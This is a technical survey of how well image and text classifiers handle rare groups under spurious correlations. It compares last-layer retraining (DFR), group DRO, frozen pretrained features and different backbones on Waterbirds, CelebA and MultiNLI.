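### SubpopBench: when a better last layer is enough

Waterbirds and CelebA have strong spurious correlations, but a rare group can do badly for other reasons. SubpopBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built for their comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets, separates four of them. It covers photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. The analysis rests on one identity:

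P(*y* | *x*) = [P(*x*_core | *y*) / P(*x*_core)] × [P(*a* | *y*, *x*_core) / P(*a* | *x*_core)] × P(*y*).

Here *x*_core is the core feature and *a* is any other attribute of the image, such as its background. The fraction that contains only *x*_core and *y* carries the true signal, which Yang and colleagues assume stays the same between training and test. The fraction that contains *a* causes errors when an attribute is correlated with a label or is rare in the training data, and P(*y*) causes errors when some classes are much more common than others.

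To find out which part of the network needs fixing, they trained the backbone in three ways (ordinary ERM, sampling equally from each group, and weighting the loss by group size) and did the same for the last layer. If group labels were missing, they balanced classes instead. The table gives the average change in WGA relative to ERM, in points:

| Problem in the training data | Rebalance the backbone's training | Rebalance the last layer's training |
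|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance: some labels are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization: some attribute values are absent | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A last layer can put less weight on a misleading attribute or make a rare class easier to predict, which is enough for the problems in the top two rows. It cannot add features for attribute values that the backbone rarely or never saw. Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM's features are good enough only for some kinds of shift.

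This qualifies the result of Izmailov and colleagues without contradicting it, since their claim concerned spurious correlations. However, a gain of 1.1 points is only weak evidence that better features help with attribute imbalance. The experiment also tests only two changes to backbone training, both forms of rebalancing, so some other training method might do more for rare or absent attributes.

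The overall ranking is consistent with the breakdown. Without any group labels, the three methods that train the backbone and then retrain the last layer had the highest average WGA over the 12 datasets, from 65.4% to 66.2%. Group DRO averaged 64.5% and ERM 59.9%.

### Objections to the evidence from DFR

DFR needs held-out images with group labels. This is a minor problem when DFR is used as a measuring tool, because benchmark datasets come with the labels. But a practitioner using DFR as a remedy may not have them or even know which groups matter, and DFR can perform much worse without them. On CelebA, it reached 73.7% without group labels in SubpopBench, compared with 88.3% with them in the original experiments.

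DFR's much better result on Waterbirds without group labels, 89.0%, is probably due to the dataset. Its validation set mixes backgrounds evenly, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier finding that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training images. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both sets while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

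They also found that two methods that work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to held-out images that the ERM network gets wrong, which come disproportionately from the rare groups. Hill and colleagues expect DFR with true group labels to be an upper limit for such methods.

Their experiment also supports the claim about features. A network trained entirely with ERM on data with a given ratio had about the same WGA as a network with only its last layer retrained on data with that ratio. The correlation between the two scores was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on a dataset of online comments. Training the whole network on balanced data therefore improved WGA little more than retraining only the last layer on it.

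Newer work tries to avoid the need for labelled held-out data. *SAGE* (2026) runs DFR on a validation set made by a generative model and reports higher WGA with little loss of average accuracy. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) argues that researchers often evaluate methods as if they knew every relevant group in the validation set, though some may be unknown in advance. That objection applies to both SAGE and DFR if nobody has thought of the spurious feature.

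A better last layer is still a real gain. Someone who needs a classifier that recognises waterbirds on land doesn't care which layer improved, and group DRO's 90.6% is as useful to them as the 91.1% from ERM followed by DFR. But group DRO needs many more group labels than DFR, and tuning it means training the whole network repeatedly, while DFR has only one setting to tune. The comparison also means that a ranking of methods on one backbone is mostly a ranking of their last layers.

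A harder objection is that a network may not use every feature that a new classifier can read from it. The ERM network in the comparison had a WGA of 68.8% as trained, and the information about birds that a new classifier could read from its features would not help someone who deployed it unchanged. DFR may also use the core feature only in part. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this on images that stack a digit on a photograph. They replaced one half of an image at a time with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The core half accounted for 69.9% of the total change under ERM and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without spurious correlation.

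Chew and Wang trace the gap to average pooling. The final convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a grid of values for each feature, with one value per image region, and the network averages each grid into a single number before the last layer. If a feature responds to the digit in one region and the photograph in another, averaging mixes the two signals, and no linear classifier can separate them. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small attention module that learns how much weight to give each region, and retrained it together with the last layer on balanced data. The core half's share rose to 95.2%.

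With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, their method beat DFR on six benchmarks by 1.2 to 4.0 points. Their scores pool all images where the cue is misleading instead of reporting the worst group, so they are not comparable with the WGA figures above. They report that the advantage persists with pretrained weights. DFR can therefore underestimate what a backbone contains. This would change the comparison between ERM and group DRO only if one mixed core and spurious features more than the other.

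Some changes also require training more than the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 classified these pictures by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

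### Attempts since 2025 to improve the features

Izmailov and colleagues left open whether any training method could clearly beat ERM's features on a given backbone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, claim to do so with a method called SCER. It computes the average feature vector of each group and derives two directions from them. The spurious direction Δ_spur is the average difference between groups with the same label and different backgrounds, and the core direction Δ_core is the average difference between groups with the same background and different labels. SCER then adds two terms to a worst-group loss:

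loss = worst-group loss + λ_spur · *L*(Δ_spur) − λ_core · *L*(Δ_core), where *L*(Δ) = (1/*m*) Σ_j ⟨β_j, Δ⟩ / ‖β_j‖.

Here β_j is the last layer's weight vector for class *j*, *m* is the number of classes, the norm accounts for how the features vary together, and the λs set the strength of each term.

SCER's gain with a pretrained ResNet-50 depends heavily on the baseline. On Waterbirds, SCER reached 91.2%, compared with 91.0% for DFR and 78.6% for group DRO, a score that Park and colleagues took from SubpopBench. In a separate comparison under the settings of Izmailov and colleagues, SCER scored 91.7% and group DRO with early stopping scored 90.7%. The gain was similar on CelebA (91.9% against 90.6%) and was 4.4 points on the text dataset MultiNLI.

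Gains were larger on a two-class version of ColorMNIST with one group missing from the training data, where SCER reached 59.6%, group DRO 44.1% and ERM 9.7%. Coloured digits look little like ImageNet photographs, so the training method may matter more there than on Waterbirds.

None of these scores shows that the features improved. *L*(Δ_spur) falls if the backbone stops encoding the background, but it also falls if the last layer's weights β become less aligned with the spurious direction. Park and colleagues support their claim with two-dimensional maps of the features, in which SCER's images cluster by bird and ERM's by background, and with heat maps of the image regions that affect the output. But ERM's features could cluster by background and still let a linear classifier identify the bird, as the DFR experiments found. Applying DFR to the backbones from SCER, group DRO and ERM would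 be a better test.

Chew and Wang ran a test of this kind. They trained a backbone on SpuCoAnimals with spectral decoupling, which penalizes large output scores to discourage the network from relying on one dominant feature. Both DFR and their own attention method then scored higher than on an ERM backbone, so spectral decoupling had improved the features. However, their main experiments start from random weights, so ERM has no ImageNet features to start from. The result is evidence that a method can produce better features than ERM when the network has to learn them from the benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for pretrained backbones.

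## Classifiers trained on frozen pretrained features

Fine-tuning mixes what a network learned in pretraining with what it learned from the benchmark. With a frozen backbone, every feature comes from pretraining, and the benchmark images affect only how much weight each feature gets.

### Ordinary last layers on 18 pretrained networks

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, trained last layers on 18 frozen networks with plain ERM, without group labels on the training images. For each network they tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, kept the one with the best WGA, and averaged three runs.

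The networks came from three families. ResNets and RegNetYs are convolutional networks, while vision transformers (ViTs) cut an image into square patches and relate the patches to one another. All had public weights from one of three kinds of pretraining: ImageNet; SWAG, in which a network learns to predict the hashtags on Instagram photographs; or SWAG followed by ImageNet. The table gives WGA on Waterbirds for ResNet-50 and for the networks available with SWAG weights:

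| Frozen network | Type | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 69.7% | – | – |
| RegNetY-16GF | convolutional | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY-32GF | convolutional | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY-128GF | convolutional | – | 84.4% | 87.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
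| ViT-H/14 | transformer | – | 82.1% | 90.1% |

The pretraining data made the largest difference. RegNetY-16GF gained 16 points when SWAG pretraining replaced ImageNet pretraining. Network size mattered much less among the networks pretrained only on ImageNet, where ResNet-152 scored 67.1%, slightly below the much smaller ResNet-50.

Mehta and colleagues also conclude that large vision transformers do better than large convolutional networks, but their results are mixed. With ImageNet pretraining, the best transformer scored 66.7% and the best convolutional network 69.7%. With SWAG alone, RegNetY-128GF beat ViT-H/14 by 2.3 points. Transformers did better only after pretraining on both SWAG and ImageNet, and even then ViT-B/16 scored lowest of the six networks. The best overall result came from a transformer, but a 2.7-point lead from three runs of one model is weak evidence for a general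 claim about architectures.

Mehta and colleagues compare the 90.1% of the frozen ViT-H/14 with 89.2% for group DRO, which they call the best published result on Waterbirds. However, group DRO had already reached 91.4% in the 2019 paper that introduced the benchmark, and DFR had reached 92.9% earlier in 2022. The comparison also changes both the backbone and the method, because the group DRO score comes from a ResNet-50. On the same ResNet-50, the frozen classifier scored 69.7%, almost 20 points below group DRO. Mehta and colleagues did not run group DRO or DFR on the ViT-H/14, so their results don't show how much a robust method would add to the stronger backbone.

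In their abstract, Mehta and colleagues write that standard training "from scratch" reaches 72%, but their results list this model as a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Waterbirds with ERM (72.6%). Networks trained with ERM from random weights score about 7% to 13%. This makes the frozen result more interesting, because fine-tuning the whole ResNet-50 with ERM gave only three points more than training a last layer on frozen features.

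### The same features with two different last layers

Researchers have fitted last layers to the unchanged features of the ImageNet ResNet-50 using both biased and group-balanced data. Mehta and colleagues used the biased Waterbirds training set. Izmailov and colleagues used DFR, which fits the last layer on group-balanced validation images. They also ran DFR after fine-tuning the backbone.

| ResNet-50 backbone | Data used to fit the last layer | WGA on Waterbirds |
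|---|---|---|
| Frozen | biased training set | 69.7% |
| Frozen | balanced validation images | 88.2% |
| Fine-tuned on Waterbirds | balanced validation images | 92.9% |

The two frozen results use identical features, so the 18.5-point gap between them measures how much fitting the last layer to biased data hurts performance. The 4.7-point gap between the two balanced results measures how much fine-tuning on Waterbirds improved the features.

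A simplified calculation explains the larger gap. In the training set, 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds appear on land, a ratio of about 62 to one. Suppose the features carry separate evidence about the bird and the background. A last layer that fits the training data well will label a bird on land "waterbird" only if the evidence from the bird favours that label by more than 62 to one. If the evidence from a gull on a forest path favours "waterbird" by 20 to one, this last layer gets it wrong. A last layer fitted to balanced data on the same features needs only better than even odds, so it labels the gull correctly.

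The calculation also explains why a stronger backbone raises WGA even when the last layer is biased. If better features raise the evidence for the gull from 20:1 to 200:1, it exceeds the threshold of 62:1, and the background no longer determines the prediction. A high score with an ordinary last layer can therefore mean that the classifier still uses the background, but the evidence from the bird usually outweighs it.

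The size of the gap depends on how the last layer is fitted. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, also trained a linear classifier on frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 features, but with a different optimizer and no weight penalty. Their WGA was 60.2%, more than nine points below Mehta and colleagues' result. They note that stochastic gradient descent can find quite different linear classifiers, some with higher WGA, especially with early stopping. A biased last layer therefore lowers WGA by closer to 28 points than 18 if the fit is not tuned for the worst group.

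Darbinyan and colleagues also tried to estimate the best WGA that a linear classifier could reach on each backbone. They fitted the classifier to part of the test set, where every bird type has an even mix of backgrounds, and scored it on the rest. They repeated this five times with different parts held out.

| Frozen backbone | WGA, biased training set | WGA, test images with balanced backgrounds | Gap |
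|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60.2% | 82.9% | 22.7 points |
| RegNetY, SWAG then ImageNet | 83.5% | 94.1% | 10.6 points |
| ViT-B/14, DINOv2 | 88.5% | 94.6% | 6.1 points |

The DINOv2 backbone is self-supervised, meaning it learned without labels. The gap is smaller for better backbones, as the odds calculation predicts. But even with the best of the three backbones, a better-fitted last layer could recover about six points, which counts against the idea that a good feature extractor is enough.

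DFR reached 88.2% on a frozen ResNet-50, above the 82.9% that Darbinyan and colleagues report as an upper bound, so their balanced scores are not true ceilings. DFR probably scored higher because it penalises large weights, which matters when a classifier has 2,048 features, and because it balances the classes as well as the backgrounds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to one in the test set, so a classifier fitted there still leans towards "landbird". The bound is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for ResNet-50.

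A robustly trained model can also lose its robustness when its last layer is refitted to biased data. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA with group DRO to a WGA of 86.3%, froze the backbone, and fitted a new last layer to the biased training data. WGA fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% from an ERM backbone. This supports the earlier finding that group DRO mainly improves the last layer. WGA after refitting rose to 64.1% when training included a penalty that pulled together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour, so training can make features more resistant to a biased last layer.

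### Features before and after fine-tuning

Izmailov and colleagues ran DFR on each model's initial weights and again after fine-tuning. They did this for 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, and language models on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate.

| Benchmark | Model | WGA after DFR, frozen | WGA after DFR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 88.2% | 92.9% |
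| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | 94% | 94.3% |
| CelebA | best model of each kind | 88.3% | 92.2% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

Training ConvNeXt Large, a recent convolutional network, on Waterbirds improved its result by 0.3 points. Its frozen pretrained features also beat the best group DRO result with a ResNet-50, which was about 91%, without any images from the Waterbirds training set. Fitting the last layer still required the group-labelled validation images.

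The 3.9-point difference in the CelebA row reflects a change of model as well as fine-tuning. The best frozen model was a ConvNeXt XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k, and the best fine-tuned model was a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on both ImageNet-22k and ImageNet-1k. Fine-tuning on CelebA improved WGA after DFR for every model in the survey.

Frozen BERT did little better on MultiNLI than random guessing among the three answers, which would score 33%, so nearly all of its final performance came from training on the benchmark. Mehta and colleagues tested only Waterbirds. These results suggest that their recipe would do much worse on text, where fine-tuning improved even DeBERTa-Large by 23 points.

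Izmailov and colleagues also trained a last layer to predict the spurious feature instead of the label, to test whether fine-tuning on biased data makes a network encode that feature more strongly. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the features of many models after fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning did not consistently change how well the features predicted the background. With BERT-Base on MultiNLI, the worst-group accuracy for predicting whether a sentence contained a negation word rose from 69.9% to 83.6% after fine-tuning, but prediction of the core feature improved far more. Training on data with a spurious correlation therefore doesn't always make a network encode the spurious feature more clearly, even when its last layer relies on it.

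### Shared species and shared photographs

Frozen features do so well on Waterbirds partly because the pretraining task resembles the benchmark. Izmailov and colleagues point out that many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k. A network that has learned to tell those species apart has already learned a harder task, so the last layer only has to sort the species into two groups.

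A separate problem is that pretraining data can contain photographs from the test set. Waterbirds takes its birds from CUB, and Caltech warns that CUB's test images may overlap with the training data of networks pretrained on ImageNet or on photographs from Flickr.

ImageNet and CUB seem to share few photographs. An undated blog post, *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, compares file checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) and reports 23 identical pairs of images. Another researcher's list of overlapping images, compiled for an earlier paper, contains 22 of the 5,794 CUB test images. Checksums miss resized or recompressed copies, so the true number may be higher.

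The Waterbirds test set also has 5,794 images. If it contains the same 22 photographs, they make up 0.4% of it. Each waterbird group has 642 test images, so even if all 22 were in one group, they could raise its accuracy by at most 3.4 points. That would matter when two methods differ by a point or two, but it could not explain a frozen network scoring 88%. Shared species are a more likely explanation for that score, although none of these experiments isolates their effect. ConvNeXt Large differs from ResNet-50 in both architecture and pretraining data, so either could explain its lead of almost six points before fine-tuning.

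Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. With ConvNeXt Large, a new way of training the backbone has little room to improve because the features already reach 94%. A ResNet-50 leaves more room, but ordinary fine-tuning adds only 4.7 points after DFR, while published ERM baselines for this network differ by about 15. Starting from random weights doesn't solve the problem either, because 4,795 images are too few for a network to learn much about birds. Waterbirds can still show whether a method weights existing features well, as DFR and similar methods claim to do.

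Work on feature learning still uses the benchmark. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) studied CLIP and SigLIP 2, a more recent model that also learned to match images with captions. When each model classified Waterbirds images by the closest caption, with no training on the benchmark, WGA was 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2. Both scores are barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that large-scale pretraining alone doesn't remove sensitivity to backgrounds.

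Their remedy adds another stage of pretraining. They paste one object onto many random backgrounds, average the network's feature vectors for those images, and train the network to produce that average whatever the background. They then freeze the network and fit an ordinary last layer. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) exceeded 90% even when every bird in the Waterbirds training set appeared on its usual background.

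The extra pretraining images for this experiment combine CUB birds with Places scenes, the two collections that make up Waterbirds. The backbone was therefore trained on images like the benchmark's before the last layer was trained. A control network trained on the same composite images with ordinary class labels had a lower WGA, so exposure to the images does not explain the whole gain.

Another check by Zaazou and Thomas gives a further reason not to rely on synthetic test images. They replaced the averaged feature vectors with two arbitrary ones, one for each class. The resulting network reached a WGA of 90.2% on synthetic images like those it had trained on, but only 11.7% on real photographs. They also tested their full method on real photographs of animals and vehicles, and those results are better evidence for a claim about features than another high score on Waterbirds would be.

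### Adjusting the features before fitting the last layer

If the features are good and the last layer is the problem, a simple change to the features before fitting a classifier may help. Darbinyan and colleagues tried removing features that respond to the background. They used a segmentation model to find the bird in each training image, then calculated how strongly each feature depended on pixels inside the bird compared with pixels outside it. Keeping only the 100 ResNet-50 features that depended most on the bird raised WGA from 60.2% to 67.7%. With DINOv2, keeping the top 100 lowered WGA from 88.5% to 79.8%, probably because each of its features mixes bird and background.

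They then trained a linear transformation to split the feature vector into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A classifier fitted to the bird part alone reached 78.7% with ResNet-50 and 93.5% with DINOv2. Keeping only the 20 directions in which the bird part varied most raised these scores to 81.7% and 94.0%, close to the balanced scores of 82.9% and 94.6%. A linear transformation can therefore largely separate bird information from background information, even where no single feature encodes only one of them. The method has little practical advantage over DFR, because it needs group labels for the training set, and those labels are enough to fit a balanced last layer directly.

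Whitening needs no group labels. It centres the features, removes the correlations between them and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the usual loss for a linear classifier with weights *w*:

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ *w*·*x*ᵢ)) + τ‖*w*‖².

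Here *x*ᵢ is the feature vector of image *i*, *y*ᵢ is its label (1 or −1), and τ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Let λⱼ be the variance of the features along their *j*-th principal direction, and let *v*ⱼ be the weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The penalty then becomes

τ Σ *v*ⱼ²/λⱼ.

A direction with a variance of 25 thus incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty of an equally informative direction with a variance of 1. If the background accounts for more of the variation between images than the bird does, the penalty favours the background. The preference remains without the penalty, because gradient descent on separable data converges towards the classifier with the widest margin, which favours high-variance directions in the same way. Whitening sets every λⱼ to 1.

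Holstege and colleagues also derive a formula for the classifier's weights after whitening, in a simple model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. In their simulation, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature. Putting those settings into their formula gives weights of about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the spurious one. Even with its larger size, the spurious feature contributes about 0.02 to the score, compared with 0.97 for the core feature.

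On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary last layer by 13.5 points. Scaling each feature separately to unit variance, a more common form of preprocessing, did worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature in BERT, in which case whitening would have nothing to correct. Whitening assumes that the misleading cue varies most, and a user who doesn't know the cue cannot check this in advance.

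Two details of the set-up affect how the result compares with the others. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned each backbone on Waterbirds before freezing its features, so the gain may differ for a network straight from ImageNet. They also kept the spurious correlation in the validation set, unlike the standard protocol, and chose the penalty by class-balanced accuracy. This makes the test more realistic, because no step relied on balanced backgrounds.

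It also left only 13 validation images of waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard version, so DFR had at most 52 images for each balanced fit. Whitening the features beforehand improved its WGA. On CelebA, where the smallest validation group has 182 images, whitening made no significant difference to DFR.

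## Results across many architectures and pretraining datasets

Experiments on frozen networks show what the networks learned in pretraining, but most researchers who use these benchmarks fine-tune. Several teams have fine-tuned dozens of pretrained networks on the same data to see how much the backbone changes worst-group accuracy (WGA) and whether a good enough backbone makes a robust training method unnecessary.

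### The 78-model survey

In 2022 Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, all with ERM. The models range from AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, to ConvNeXt and several kinds of vision transformer. They were pretrained on ImageNet-1k or the larger ImageNet-22k. All models on a given benchmark used the same learning rate, weight penalty and number of epochs.

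They then plotted each model's average accuracy against its WGA before and after DFR replaced its last layer. Before DFR, the two are only loosely related. On Waterbirds, many models with different average accuracies have a WGA of about 20%. On CelebA, the models with the highest average accuracy all have a WGA between 40% and 50%. After DFR, the points lie close to a straight line on both datasets, and the models with the best average accuracy also have the best WGA.

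Average accuracy on CelebA is a poor guide to the WGA of the networks as trained, because it weights groups by their training proportions and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Raising accuracy on blond men from 40% to 90% would raise the average by only 0.4 points. The model with the best WGA, a ResNet-101, had an average accuracy of 95.45%, while ConvNeXt XLarge had a lower WGA and an average of 96.2%.

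After DFR, the models differ mainly in their features, and average accuracy reflects how good those features are in the common groups. Someone without group labels for most of their data could therefore choose a backbone by average accuracy, but only if they then refit the last layer on balanced images.

### Backbone and method on Waterbirds

The best Waterbirds result in the survey came from ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then on ImageNet-1k. The table compares it with the usual ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-1k:

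| Backbone | WGA with ERM | WGA after DFR | Gain from DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.8% | 91.1% | 22.3 points |
| ConvNeXt Large | 88.9% | 97.2% | 8.3 points |
| Gain from the backbone | 20.1 points | 6.1 points | |

DFR raises WGA by 22.3 points with the weaker backbone and by 8.3 points with the stronger one. Switching to the stronger backbone raises WGA by 20.1 points without DFR and by 6.1 points with it. Making both changes raises WGA by 28.4 points, which is 14 points less than the sum of the two larger gains (42.4 points, enough to push WGA above 100%). Those 14 points are improvement that either change can deliver alone but that counts only once when the two are combined.

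Part of this overlap comes from measuring in percentage points, since a model at 89% worst-group accuracy can gain at most 11 more. DFR reduced worst-group error by 71% with ResNet-50 (from 31.2% to 8.9%) and by 75% with ConvNeXt Large (from 11.1% to 2.8%). Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt Large reduced it by 64% under ERM and by 69% after DFR. Measured by the share of errors removed, each change helps about as much with the other as without it.

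The overlap still matters when reading a results table, because a score of about 90% could come from a ResNet-50 with a robust method or a ConvNeXt Large without one. A new method can also gain at most 11 points over ERM on ConvNeXt Large, compared with 31 on ResNet-50.

These figures are approximate. In another experiment in the same paper, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 92.9% after DFR, which would reduce the backbone's gain in that column from 6.1 points to 4.3. Waterbirds also contains some mislabelled images, so a difference between two models that both score above 95% may partly reflect label errors.

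### Backbone and method on CelebA

On CelebA the backbone makes little difference. The ResNet-101's 51% was the highest WGA that any of the 78 models reached with ERM, so it serves as an upper limit for ConvNeXt Large in this comparison:

| Backbone | WGA with ERM | WGA after DFR | Gain from DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 89.4% | 45.4 points |
| ConvNeXt Large | at most 51% | 92.2% | at least 41 points |
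| Gain from the backbone | at most 7 points | 2.8 points | |

DFR added at least 41 points with either backbone, while changing the backbone added at most seven points with either method. No model in the survey trained with ERM came close to a ResNet-50 with DFR.

Class proportions alone do not explain the contrast with Waterbirds, because the imbalance is slightly milder in CelebA. Its training set has about 48 non-blond men for every blond man, while Waterbirds has 62 landbirds on land for every waterbird on land. The difference may lie in how strong the evidence for the rare label can get. A network with good enough features can clearly identify a gull, but blond shades into light brown, and the annotators had to draw the line somewhere. If the evidence for "blond" is often moderate, a stronger backbone will not make it outweigh odds of 48 to one. The lower ceiling after DFR (92.2%, against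 97.2% on Waterbirds) fits this explanation, though none of these surveys tested it.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers compare every patch of an image with every other patch, so they might be better at telling a bird from its surroundings. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this by fine-tuning networks all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With ERM on Waterbirds, the transformer ViT-B/16 reached a WGA of 89.3%. Their best BiT network, an enlarged ResNet, reached 80.5% with more than twice as many parameters (211 million versus 86 million).

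They offer three further pieces of evidence that the transformer relies less on the background:

- They pasted each bird onto both a water scene and a land scene, and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same when the background changed. The figure was 93.9% for ViT-B/16, and the transformers scored higher overall than the BiT networks. The test used all 11,788 birds in CUB, however, and so included birds from the training set.
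- They removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set. A small BiT network fell almost to chance, while a transformer of similar size lost less. Ghosal and Li conclude that transformers learn more from the few images that break the correlation.
- They mapped which image patches receive the most attention. In ViT-B/16 these lay on the bird, even for waterbirds on land. In the much smaller ViT-Ti/16 they lay on the background for such images.

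With frozen backbones, ViT-B/16 and the largest BiT network both scored 68.3%, so the transformer's lead appeared only when the whole network was fine-tuned on Waterbirds. This fits their second point. The attention maps are weaker evidence because they show which parts of an image a successful transformer focuses on, but not whether a convolutional network with the same score would focus on different parts.

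Izmailov and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this work. Their convolutional ConvNeXt Large scored 88.9% with ERM after pretraining on similar data. They saw no qualitative difference between the two kinds of network across the survey.

The reply does not settle the question, because the two teams got very different results from ConvNeXt. The table gives Ghosal and Li's WGA on Waterbirds for four families of networks, each in three sizes, under ERM:

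| Family | Type | ImageNet-1k: small, medium, large | ImageNet-21k: small, medium, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | transformer | 65.1%, 69.8%, 69.6% | 76.2%, 80.8%, 82.5% |
| Swin | transformer | 50.7%, 62.5%, 61.7% | 78.5%, 83.2%, 87.5% |
| BiT | convolutional | 63.5%, 64.9%, 60.3% | 75.1%, 77.5%, 80.5% |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 63.2%, 67.6%, 66.1% | 69.6%, 74.2%, 76.7% |

Their largest ConvNeXt, the Base version, scored 76.7%, about 12 points below the ConvNeXt Large in the other survey. Size probably explains only a little of this gap, since going from the medium to the largest ConvNeXt added 2.5 points. The extra round of ImageNet-1k pretraining may explain some of it, and the fine-tuning settings probably explain much of the rest. The evidence for transformers is the gap between ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt Base, which is no larger than this gap between two ConvNeXts.

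Each team's settings may also have favoured its own conclusion. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that their shared settings were poor for some transformers. Ghosal and Li enlarged the images to 384 × 384 pixels for their transformers but do not mention doing so for BiT. Higher resolution could easily help on Waterbirds, where the bird fills a small part of the picture.

Ghosal and Li also report a WGA of 94.1% for ViT-B/16 on CelebA, but this isn't directly comparable with the 51% ceiling because they classify grey hair instead of blond hair. In their training set, 80% of the grey-haired people are men, a much weaker correlation than in the blond-hair task. Their smallest BiT network scores 87.7% on the grey-hair task.

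### Architecture crossed with pretraining data

A cleaner comparison would vary the architecture and the pretraining data separately and tune every combination. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, came close to this. They fine-tuned seven pretrained networks with five training methods on five datasets, 1,330 models in all, and searched for good settings in each case. Four of the networks form a grid of two architectures and two pretraining datasets. These are their WGA figures on Waterbirds, averaged over five runs:

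| Method | Backbone | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | ResNet-50 | 80.7% | 82.9% | 2.2 points |
| Group balancing | ViT-B/16 | 76.3% | 88.5% | 12.2 points |
| Group DRO | ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 86.6% | −1.0 point |
| Group DRO | ViT-B/16 | 87.0% | 92.6% | 5.6 points |

The rows marked group balancing carry the name ERM in the paper, although the method uses group labels.

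With group balancing, the ResNet-50 led by 4.4 points after ImageNet-1k pretraining, and the transformer led by 5.6 points after ImageNet-21k pretraining. So which architecture is more robust depends on the pretraining data. Ghosal and Li's figures are consistent with this. With ImageNet-1k weights, neither kind of network has a clear lead, while with ImageNet-21k weights, the two largest transformers beat the two largest convolutional networks.

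As in the Waterbirds comparison above, the effects of backbone and method overlap. Across the seven networks, WGA ranged over 12.2 points with group balancing but only 6.0 points with group DRO. A survey that uses plain ERM will therefore report larger differences between backbones than one that uses a robust method.

Even this grid does not control for model size. ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 24 million, so differences between their results could come from size as well as architecture.

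### Do larger models rely more on spurious features?

Researchers disagreed about the effect of model size before any of these surveys. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models did worse on the rare groups. They varied the width of a ResNet-10, a small relative of ResNet-50, on CelebA and the number of random projections of frozen ResNet-18 features on Waterbirds. In both cases they weighted the loss so that every group counted equally.

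On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet-10 had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 73.4% and the best model that fitted all the training data reached 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size throughout.

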